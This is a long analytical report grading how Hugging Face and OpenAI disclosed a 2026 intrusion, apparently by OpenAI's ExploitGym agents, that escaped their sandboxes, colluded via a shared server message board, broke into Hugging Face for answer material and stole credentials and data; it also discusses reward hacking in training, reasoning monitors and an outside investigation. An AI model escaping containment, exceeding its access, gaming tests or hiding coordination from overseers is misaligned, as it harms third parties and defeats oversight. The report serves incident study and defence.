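Spaces is the part of Hugging Face's site where users build and share AI applications. An application often needs passwords or keys to use other services, and its owner can store them with Hugging Face as "secrets". On Friday 31 May 2024, Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces earlier that week and suspected that the intruder had reached some of the secrets.

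Some of these secrets were tokens, which let a program act for a Hugging Face user. Hugging Face revoked the tokens and, according to SC Media, emailed the affected users before it published the notice. It also advised users to replace their keys and switch to a newer kind of token with narrower permissions. Gülen (2024) reported in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* that the company had informed law enforcement and data protection agencies.

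Hugging Face did not say how many people were affected. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* described the number as unconfirmed, and TechTarget titled its report *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*. The number mattered because secrets can include keys to other companies' services, which Hugging Face could not revoke. According to BTW Media, the emails went to users whose tokens Hugging Face had revoked, so a user who had stored only other companies' keys may have received no email and wrongly concluded that they were safe.

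As one of its repairs, Hugging Face abolished tokens shared by whole organisations, partly to make activity easier to trace. This suggests it may have given no number because it could not tell who had used what. If so, it should have told users that.

Hugging Face warned people quickly and told them what to do, but it explained almost nothing about the incident and appears never to have published a full report. BTW Media's later review still relies mainly on the original notice, and the public does not know how the intruder got in or how long the access lasted.

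### The notice of 16 July 2026

An AI agent entered Hugging Face's production systems, which run its public service, on Saturday 11 July 2026. Hugging Face cut off the agent's access on Monday 13 July and told the public on Thursday 16 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was already much more informative than its 2024 notice. It explained that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to exploit flaws in the software that processes users' uploads, then collected credentials and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face had closed the way in, replaced the affected credentials and informed law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution and check their accounts for unusual activity.

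Hugging Face was confident that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but said it did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, since the agent came from an OpenAI evaluation with reduced safeguards, but Hugging Face had clearly presented the question as open.

Hugging Face also disclosed a setback in its investigation. Staff wanted AI models to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. Other companies could act on this information immediately by choosing and testing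 a model before they needed one.

Hugging Face wrote that it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data. Okta and LastPass had both reassured customers at a similar stage and later had to retract their assurances. Hugging Face gave one assurance, that its published software was clean, and said it had checked this.

Hugging Face was less frank in the notice about detection. It credited its AI-assisted monitoring with catching the attack and did not mention any delay. But its list of improvements included paging someone about serious alerts within minutes, "any day of the week", which suggests that this may not have happened over the weekend of the attack.

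### The technical timeline

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) confirmed this guess. The company published the timeline on 27 July, 14 days after it cut off the agent. Some coverage implies a later date, probably because commentators wrote about it on 28 and 29 July.

The timeline covers about 17,600 actions by the agent, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze, lists daily totals that add up to 17,613, with 44% of the actions on 11 July.

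Hugging Face could be this precise because it had unusually good evidence. The agent had directed the attack from a computing environment that an unknown outsider had left open to the internet. While responding to the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agent's logs from that environment and matched them with its own records. Part of the material was encrypted. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and staff found the rest after working out the agent's encryption.

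The timeline also corrected the notice's account of how the intruding agent got in. The notice had described two flaws that let the agent run code. According to the timeline, the first flaw only let it read files, which contained passwords and keys, and the second let it run commands. Engineers elsewhere needed the correction because a defence that only blocks unauthorised code would not have stopped the agent from reading those files.

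Hugging Face was frank about its own part in the damage. It had mistakenly given one shared credential full administrative rights over several groups of servers, so the agent gained control of all of them when it stole that credential. noze considers this the most instructive detail of the attack's busiest day and argues that ordinary configuration mistakes like this one turned a break-in into a serious incident.

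The timeline also explains the slow response. Several security tools had flagged unusual activity, and an AI system had connected their alerts and identified an attack. But as Hatagale explains in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, the system did not raise the alert's priority or page the staff on call. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* calls this the company's most important disclosure. noze reads the same passage as a failure to connect the alerts. Hatagale's reading is more likely, since Hugging Face said in its first notice that it found the intrusion by connecting the alerts.

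If a tool recognised the attack before any person did, Hugging Face detected it earlier than its response suggests, so it took longer to report the attack than it appears. It is unclear how much earlier the tool recognised it, but the agent spent only about two and a half days inside the company's systems. The public therefore heard within about five days of detection at most, which still earns the top grade.

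The start date is less certain. Cross (2026) reported in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* that OpenAI's agents had begun probing Hugging Face on 13 May. If so, the recovered campaign began on 9 July, but Hugging Face may have been able to detect signs of the agents much earlier.

### How the scope grew

In its first notice, Hugging Face summarised the damage as access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The timeline describes a much deeper intrusion. The table combines the timeline's findings as reported in noze's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

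| Matter | Notice of 16 July | Timeline of 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' data | Still under assessment | Five datasets, and technical records of searches |
| Internal data | A "limited set" of datasets | One internal database, which the agent read but did not change |
| Credentials | "Several" | Many, including 136 keys stored together |
| Servers | Several internal groups reached | Administrative control over several groups |
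| Source code | Published software verified clean | Some repositories reached, with permission to change code, but no unauthorised change found |

The word "internal" is the hardest to defend, because the timeline lists the five datasets as customer content. If these were the datasets Hugging Face had called internal on 16 July, its description was wrong on the point that mattered most to customers. They may have been different datasets, and the notice did say that the assessment of customers' data was unfinished. Either way, the word "limited" gave readers little idea that an intruder had gained administrative control.

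Hugging Face had a better excuse for writing "several credentials". Most of the stolen secrets were hard to find in the logs, so an early count could have been far too low, but the company could still have warned that the number might rise.

Hugging Face's statement about its published software proved accurate, but it left out that the agent had obtained permission to change source code. The company may not have known this on 16 July. Customers could reasonably have taken the statement to mean that the agent had never been in a position to change the code.

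Rob Lee, former chief of research at SANS, a security training organisation, wrote that Hugging Face had rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because staff could not distinguish the agent's leftover test code from software meant to hide an intruder. Hugging Face's first notice mentioned only rebuilding "the compromised nodes". Lee helped write a review of the incident for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which Hugging Face's response team checked.

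Hugging Face did answer the question about customers' data in the timeline. In the summary that Schneier quotes, it wrote that the agent had accessed the content of five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test the agent was trying to cheat on. It also wrote that the only customer records the agent had read were technical data about searches. The summary does not include the number of people who made those searches, and it is unclear when Hugging Face contacted the datasets' owners.

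In this answer, Hugging Face acknowledged that the agent had reached customers' data and described which data. Others oversimplified the answer and got it wrong. noze wrote that the review had found no customer data affected, and Lee wrote that, according to Hugging Face, no user data was taken.

Hugging Face found no sign of bulk copying from the database, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that this does not mean nothing left its systems. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* supports this warning. The security firm's automated monitoring found two public repositories where the agent had stored its working material during the attack. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of the 547 items, some of them stolen files that were still largely intact. Other people could have copied the same files, and anyone whose information was in them would want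 to know whether that had happened.

Hugging Face changed its timeline after publication. On 29 July, it clarified that the agent had not hacked Modal, the company hosting the computing environment from which the agent directed the attack, and that one of Modal's customers had left that environment open. It also distinguished the whole campaign, which lasted four and a half days, from the two and a half days the agent spent inside Hugging Face's systems. On 30 July, it clarified that the people who maintain the test had played no part in OpenAI's evaluation. It also stopped calling the five datasets answer keys and said only that they appeared to be connected to the test's solutions.

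These changes made the timeline fairer to outsiders and more accurate about the evidence. But Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, wrote that Hugging Face made the change about Modal "quietly". The post links to a copy of its text on GitHub, where readers can normally see earlier versions. That is better than an untraceable edit, but people who had already read the post would not know to look for changes.

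### What researchers praised and what they missed

Willison (2026) called the timeline "extremely detailed" and compared it to a crash course in modern attack methods. The timeline was more useful to security specialists than Anthropic's espionage report because it described the agent's behaviour step by step and quoted actual commands. Elastic, which sells security software, matched the steps to its intrusion-detection rules. Hatagale suggested replaying the recorded actions against a company's own defences to see how far the agent would get before setting off an alarm.

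The animated replay that Hugging Face published with the timeline shows only representative examples of the commands. The company also removed or generalised credentials, computer names and indicators of compromise. It had to remove live credentials. Leaving out the indicators was a loss to other organisations, but probably a small one, because the agent relied on public services and discarded more than a hundred of its communication addresses after a single use.

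Much of the praise came from companies that sell protection against this kind of attack and benefit from the attention, but their judgement of the timeline seems right. Hugging Face also disclosed a badly configured credential and an alert that did not reach the staff on call, when it could easily have blamed everything on an extraordinary AI attacker.

noze's main complaint was that nobody outside the company had confirmed the findings. Hugging Face had hired forensic specialists, but it does not appear to have published their conclusions. Cloudflare, by contrast, could cite CrowdStrike's separate assessment of its 2023 intrusion. The files HiddenLayer recovered provide some independent evidence of what the agent took, but they cannot show everything it reached. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents'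 conduct from inside OpenAI, so it does not fill this gap either.

OpenAI's account, given at a security conference in August, supports one of Hugging Face's claims. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

Forlini wanted to know when Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, which neither the company nor the FBI had made clear. She also noticed that the timeline did not name the product whose flaw had let the agent out of OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI named it the next day. Hugging Face could not be expected to explain everything that happened inside OpenAI.

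| Incident | Start | First notice | Speed | Technical detail | Root cause | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Spaces secrets | Not published | 31 May 2024 | Middling | Poor | Poor | Middling |
| Intrusion by OpenAI's agent | 11 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Good | Good | Good | Good |

The start date for the second incident is the day the agent entered Hugging Face's production systems, not the day its campaign began elsewhere. The scope grade is slightly generous because the number of people behind the searches is missing.

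### Why candour may be easier for a victim

Comparing the timeline with OpenAI's brief update of the same week makes Hugging Face look better than it deserves, because the two companies faced very different risks in disclosing details. Readers could blame most of the incident on OpenAI, so Hugging Face could admit a bad configuration without appearing to be the main culprit. Every new detail from OpenAI, by contrast, concerned damage its own models had done to someone else.

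The two companies also faced different legal risks. Schneier, a security expert, asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A commenter on his post replied that intent would be hard to prove. Even so, OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to examine every sentence about what its staff had known. Hugging Face's customers might conceivably have sued it over the misconfigured credential, but a detailed record of the attack would help Hugging Face if it sought compensation from OpenAI.

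Hugging Face's account was also good advertising for the company, whose business is built around openly available models. It described commercial models that refused to help and an open-weight model that did the work. The refusals were real, though, and the lesson was useful to other defenders.

Companies that are victims of an attack are not always candid about it, as Okta and LastPass showed. Hugging Face was also a victim in 2024, and it did not publish the cause or any numbers. The intruder was unknown and the stolen secrets belonged to users, so a fuller report would have drawn attention mainly to Hugging Face's own security. In 2026, the culprit was better known and the company had far better evidence.

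## OpenAI's account of its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access. Instead they left messages for one another on a shared server, found ways onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to look for material that would help them pass the test. An unreleased research model led the intrusion, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, also took part.

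OpenAI took responsibility for the intrusion on 21 July and published its full report on 26 August. Its account became more candid over those five weeks, but it did not make the most damaging admissions, about what staff had noticed before the break-in, until the full report.

### An account in four stages

| Date | Form | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | First notice | Its models were responsible, and had escaped a test through an unknown software flaw |
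| 28 and 29 July | Dated updates | The flaw was in a product called Artifactory. The agents had also entered four accounts on other services |
| 5 August | Talk at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had been exchanging messages since May, and had crashed Artifactory on 4 July |
| 26 August | Full report of 37 pages, with a companion blog post | Staff had seen the messages in late May, and had let the test continue after an alert on 27 June |

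OpenAI's first notice was fairly specific, given that the company had learned of its role only the day before. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, explained that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and called the findings preliminary. But it also invited security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models and included a chart of how well various models could hack. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called the notice "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The promotional passages support his view, although OpenAI admitted its role plainly. It also had little choice but to do so, because it had told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were involved.

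Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodged reporters' questions about the incident on 23 July. The next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). In OpenAI's first notice, Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had praised the two companies' collaboration. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that by 25 July he was asking OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them.

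The seven bullet points of 28 July answered some questions, but The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* noted that OpenAI had yet to address many others. The talk on 5 August was much more informative. Willison's timeline, based on the video of the talk, shows that the July break-in followed two months of trouble inside OpenAI.

OpenAI revised parts of its account. In the first notice, it wrote that the agents had moved through its research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. In the later versions, it wrote that they got online by making Artifactory, an internet-connected server that supplies software packages, send requests on their behalf. OpenAI did not point out the change, but it had warned that the first version was preliminary.

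OpenAI was more open about correcting its description of the research model. The first notice called the model "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon get it. On 28 July OpenAI said that the model was a prototype it had never meant to release, and that no models planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face.

OpenAI had worded that assurance narrowly. In August it disclosed that on 19 July another internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra model, had regained administrator access to Artifactory. This was not the version of Astra intended for release, and it did not attack Hugging Face, so the July statement was accurate, but it was more reassuring than it should have been. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called this disclosure one of only two important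 new facts in the August report, along with the fact that staff had seen the agents' messages and let them carry on.

OpenAI's full report, published in August, omits some facts that the company had already made public. At Black Hat, OpenAI's speakers said that the agents had exploited misconfigured accounts with excessive permissions while taking over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The August report describes the takeover but not the misconfigurations. In its July update, OpenAI said that the agents had accessed four accounts on other services, two of which they had only read from, and that agents had entered "a few" more during other evaluations. The August report describes only the two accounts that the agents used in the attack.

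### How long it took

The intervals look very different depending on where the count starts.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days before the first notice |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | About 26 May | 56 |
| A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | 27 June | 24 |
| Staff find that agents have taken control of Artifactory | 5 July | 16 |
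| The break-in at Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 10 |
| Hugging Face publishes its notice | 16 July | 5 |
| An alert starts the investigation that identifies OpenAI's agents | 19 July | 2 |

The full report came 36 days after the first notice, which is quick for an investigation of this size.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal and counted from the start of the break-in. OpenAI later said it told Hugging Face on 20 July, which makes the gap nine days. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for eight of those days and spent about one finding out, though the headline could give the impression that it knew and kept quiet.

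The nine days still mattered, because Hugging Face spent them investigating an unknown attacker. But OpenAI was slow because it had failed to watch its own agents, and once it understood what they had done, it disclosed the intrusion quickly.

OpenAI's reporting looks worse if the agents' takeover of Artifactory counts as a separate incident. Staff recognised the takeover on 5 July, and OpenAI first described it publicly 31 days later, at Black Hat. This silence was normal, because companies seldom announce compromises of internal research servers that hold no customer data. But it left other laboratories running similar tests without a warning that agents could take over such a server.

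### The signals OpenAI missed

The incident began when OpenAI accidentally gave some agents impossible tasks during training. In one case, an agent needed a file that was missing. On 12 May it left a note on Artifactory asking whether any other agent had the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board.

By 26 May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI wrote that around the same time "an internal team" saw an agent using the board and saw agents going online where this was not allowed. OpenAI did not identify the team or explain what it did next.

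The team's late-May observation mattered more than its brief mention in the August report suggests. According to Willison's timeline of the Black Hat talk, OpenAI started training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June and gave it access to the same server, where it could read messages that earlier agents had left. This appears to be the model that later led the attack. The August report confirms that the attacking model trained while the board existed, but omits the date. If the observation had reached the right people, OpenAI would have had about two weeks to close the board before training began.

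On 27 June a security tool detected a program checking OpenAI's research network for ways into other machines. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

OpenAI did not give the responders' reasons for that decision. They may have expected hostile-looking traffic during the run, since ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. But they had correctly worked out that the agents were communicating and moving beyond their own sandboxes, which the test did not call for, and still drew the wrong conclusion.

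The responders also seem to have missed how far the agents had already got. The evening before the alert, agents had created two administrator accounts on Artifactory. OpenAI did not find evidence of this until 5 July, almost nine days later, and only because the agents' heavy use had crashed the server.

OpenAI's response on 5 July was competent by ordinary standards. Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used. The next day, staff reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. But they treated the episode as a server fault to be repaired and did not ask why so many agents had attacked the server. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and that afternoon they started a new message board.

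OpenAI explained that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board on 5 July or understand what the agents' communication meant. WIRED reported that Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, had already written on X in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". The full report shows that other staff had seen the board in late May and that responders had described it on 27 June. Stuckey may well have been referring only to the leaders, or may not yet have known what the investigation would find, but readers of his post would have concluded that nobody at OpenAI knew.

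The report's timeline suggests further warning signs that OpenAI did not discuss. The rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, the day before tests resumed. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that was trying to get online, and the agent then found a way around them. Such blocked attempts are often the easiest warnings to catch, because the defences have already detected them. OpenAI did not say whether either incident produced an alert or whether anyone looked into it.

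### OpenAI as a worried customer

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI did so as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over one of the company's servers. Twelve days later, the company read about an AI agent that had broken into a site full of AI test data, and apparently nobody involved connected the two incidents. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this detail.

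OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, while investigating the previous day's alert. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced, among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

It is unclear when Hugging Face found that name. If Hugging Face had been able to publish the name as an indicator of compromise on 16 July, OpenAI could have recognised its own server four days sooner.

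OpenAI wrote in its first notice that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on its own network, but OpenAI learned about the break-in at Hugging Face from Hugging Face.

### Testing the stated causes

OpenAI attributed the incident to weaknesses in its security, monitoring, model training and staff escalation of warnings. Its evidence was strongest for the training explanation. OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. It had let the agents reason for far longer than it allows for customers, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in.

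OpenAI also reviewed old training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them when their normal tools failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* explained that training had sometimes rewarded this. One agent, assigned to recreate a program without seeing it, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and was rewarded for succeeding. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, and it makes OpenAI look more to blame, because the agents were partly doing what training had taught them.

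The full report is less helpful about why the agents chose Hugging Face, saying that they were looking for solutions online. OpenAI's companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that most of the agents already had the answers, which they had obtained by cheating. They kept attacking because they believed the test's scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the intrusion gained them nothing. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that published their own findings the same day, also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have stopped the agents who already had them.

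Hugging Face's evidence supports OpenAI's claim that the agents were working on the test and not trying to cause damage. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent used a setting that only simulates the result whenever it gave a cloud service a destructive command.

OpenAI's account of the security failure is accurate but flattering. OpenAI emphasised that the agents had found previously unknown flaws, and called the episode "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) argued that the failure was much more ordinary. OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another but connected them all to a shared server that could reach the internet, and sandbox designers have known for decades to plan for escapes.

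The details in OpenAI's own report support Horatau's view. OpenAI had given the agents one shared set of credentials for Artifactory, and they turned it into a message board without exploiting any software flaw. On 19 July they took control of one of OpenAI's machines through a flaw that was already public. New flaws did play a large part, and agents this persistent might also have broken into a better-designed network. But a company can more easily admit that an unknown flaw in outside software was the cause than that its own decision to connect everything to one server was.

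The word "outlier" is also hard to accept, because agents in several separate training runs and tests misused the same server between May and July. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI employee told TIME that models had escaped from sandboxes before, and Reuters reported that the company did not monitor models under evaluation by default.

OpenAI was least forthcoming about escalation. Its full report said that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post published the same day, OpenAI wrote that they "should have", and admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings had contributed to the incident. By writing "should have", OpenAI conceded that staff made a mistake, not just that an earlier response was possible. The difference may only reflect different authors, but the more cautious wording is in the document that lawyers and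 regulators are most likely to quote.

Hindsight also explains less than OpenAI implied. Staff could not have known beforehand that the agents would attack Hugging Face, but they did see the agents using the internet when the agents were supposed to have no access to it.

OpenAI has put off explaining why the staff who saw the message board didn't pass the information on. It described its report as a technical one and said it was still reviewing how it handles incidents in which its models misbehave. It did not give a date for finishing that review or promise to publish the result. Meanwhile, it announced new rules about who must respond to a warning and who may stop a test. The rules are sensible, but readers can't judge whether they fit the problem until they have that explanation. The team needs training if it did not understand what it saw, but different managers or incentives if it understood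 and worried about delaying research.

### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI's most reassuring claim is that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring programs read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI had used them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but it acknowledged that it had not run them on the tests in this incident.

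This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". A program searching for such statements should have found them easily.

Two things weaken the claim, though. OpenAI adjusted the monitor it used in its investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in this incident, and it did not make clear how much of that adjustment went into the current system. If much of it did, the current system was tested on behaviour it had already been adjusted to recognise. A fairer test would measure how well it detects new kinds of misbehaviour.

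OpenAI also didn't publish how often the system raises false alarms. A monitor that flags almost everything could catch every real problem, but staff would soon learn to ignore it.

The claim is vague about timing as well. The agents got back onto the internet more than three days before they first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server. "More than a day" could mean that the monitor would have missed the first two days of unauthorised activity, or that OpenAI was being cautious. OpenAI did not specify which action would have triggered the monitor.

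The bigger difficulty is that OpenAI had already received an alarm on 27 June and had let the test continue. Another alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently. OpenAI's new procedure addresses this by saying that responders should pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders of 27 June would probably have had to stop the run, since their investigation had confirmed that the activity was real. The new rule therefore matters more than the monitor, and OpenAI would have made a stronger case by emphasising it.

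OpenAI also said that the safeguards in its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise other systems by more than 99%. It based this claim on experiments it designed after the intrusion, in which it repeated ExploitGym tests with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The result suggests that the instructions given to agents may strongly affect this behavior, but the report does not include the instructions used in the original test.

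### What critics found missing

Forlini pointed out on the day of publication that OpenAI had not disclosed its prompt. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a company can use as they are or rewrite, and OpenAI did not say which it had done. When Forlini asked, it did not respond. If OpenAI's own experiments show that instructions and surrounding software can make a hundredfold difference, the original wording is central evidence. A prompt that urged agents to succeed by any means would shift much of the blame from the model to whoever wrote the prompt. OpenAI could have published the prompt without helping attackers much, since the standard versions are available with the test.

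Forlini also found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's timeline. The report contains no code extracts and almost none of the messages that agents wrote to each other. Mowshowitz similarly complained that it left out the reasoning of both the models and OpenAI's employees. OpenAI has a reasonable answer about the models, because it quoted many of their thoughts and messages in the companion post. These quotations are some of the most revealing passages in its account. In one, an agent hesitates to attack Hugging Face, sees another agent post "GO" on the message board, and treats this as permission. The quotations would have been more useful in the full report, where readers could have matched them to the timeline.

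WIRED asked OpenAI why staff who knew about the message board had not told the executives responsible for security. A spokesperson did not answer the question and restated the report, saying that with hindsight OpenAI could have responded earlier and that its continuing work would lead to further improvements. WIRED also noticed that Artifactory failed late on 4 July but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 5 July, and that the report does not explain the delay. Jake Williams, a security researcher quoted in the article, asked why OpenAI had not been monitoring the tests long before the break-in if it had signs that agents were attacking Artifactory.

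OpenAI could have published a blameless postmortem explaining, without naming anyone, what the responders knew on 27 June, which instructions they were following and why stopping the run seemed unnecessary. It kept the staff anonymous but did not give this explanation, which is what makes anonymity worthwhile.

OpenAI also does not name one of the affected organisations, a storage service it calls "Organization 1". The agents found a leaked password for a customer's account there and used the account to store stolen credentials and attack tools from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI reported no sign of harm to the service beyond that account. It did not explain why it withheld the name, although it named Modal, whose customer's application the agents also misused. The service may have asked for anonymity. The omission probably endangers nobody, since the damage appears to have been small, but it prevents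 outsiders from asking the service whether it agrees with OpenAI's version of events.

Critics paid less attention to how OpenAI described the damage. Its summary of the intrusion mentions "limited internal data" from Hugging Face and four private code repositories. The timeline at the end of the same report describes "large-scale exfiltration" from Hugging Face's cloud systems, meaning that the agents copied out a great deal of data. It also lists a 731-megabyte private file they took from a user's account. Both descriptions might be defensible if the summary meant only certain kinds of data. But most readers will see only the summary, so OpenAI should have used the stronger description there too.

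OpenAI's report also goes further than Hugging Face's own timeline in saying that agents modified a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change, which never reached the released software. Hugging Face had reported finding no unauthorised change to its source code. The two statements are compatible if Hugging Face meant only code it had accepted, but neither company has addressed the difference.

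A smaller inconsistency concerns the start date. The main text begins on 8 May, when an agent accidentally wrote a file to Artifactory, but the closing timeline dates the first known instance of an agent doing so to 20 April. OpenAI doesn't explain the 18-day difference.

| Incident | Start | First notice | Speed | Technical detail | Root cause | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | 11 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | Good | Good | Good | Middling |

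The grade for speed counts from the alert of 19 July. The grade for technical detail reflects a timeline that gives times to the minute and names the vulnerable product, though it includes no code. The grade for root cause is generous. OpenAI admitted to missed signals, a poor decision and training that rewarded the wrong behaviour, which is more than most companies admit, but the grade should fall if OpenAI never publishes the findings of its incident-handling review. Scope does not get the top grade because OpenAI never counted the accounts that agents entered in other evaluations, or said what it could not determine from its logs.

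### Why CrowdStrike worked for the lawyers

In its July update and the introduction to its August report, OpenAI described the security firm CrowdStrike as an external adviser that helped to validate OpenAI's findings. In the section on the company's response, OpenAI described CrowdStrike as one of several outside experts "retained to assist counsel".

OpenAI did not explain this arrangement, but companies usually do this to bring the investigators' findings under legal privilege. OpenAI had good reason to expect legal trouble, since its agents had broken into another company. By the time it published the report, state attorneys general had told it to preserve evidence and one had issued a subpoena.

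The arrangement may not protect everything from disclosure in court, as Capital One found with Mandiant's report. OpenAI wrote that its advisers, including CrowdStrike, also helped it find improvements to its technology and procedures, which a company would want even without a lawsuit. An opponent in court could also argue that OpenAI should not be able to cite CrowdStrike's support in public while keeping the firm's work secret.

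Readers know that CrowdStrike was involved but not what it concluded. Cloudflare had at least reported what CrowdStrike concluded about its 2023 intrusion. OpenAI did not say which of its findings CrowdStrike had checked, whether the firm disagreed with any of them, or whether it had examined the decisions of 27 June and 5 July.

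## The independent investigation of the OpenAI incident and its limits

OpenAI did not publish CrowdStrike's conclusions, but it let two other outside groups publish their own. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control, released a joint 91-page report on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's. The investigation was independent in the basic sense that outsiders saw OpenAI's internal records and published what they found. But OpenAI set the period they could examine and excluded its own conduct from the investigation, so the report contains much more about the agents than about OpenAI.

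### Who investigated, and on what terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, carried out the investigation. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour.

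The investigators took no fee. OpenAI gave them free use of its models to analyse the records. METR and Redwood Research valued this use at about $400,000.

OpenAI originally planned one visit of two days to its offices. The investigators ended up spending six days there over three visits.

| Visit | Records available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then some 200 more and the full message board | Too much doubt about the records for confident conclusions |
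| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and messages | A better understanding of the agents' reasoning, but most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | A nearly complete record of the agents on the message board |

Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning, and many ran to millions of words. The investigators also talked at length with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model that had led the attack, which OpenAI said was off limits to its own researchers too.

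### What the investigation changed in the public account

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, though some only briefly. OpenAI's companion post quoted several agents that refused, which gives a more hopeful impression than that figure does. The investigators also searched all the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a person. They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

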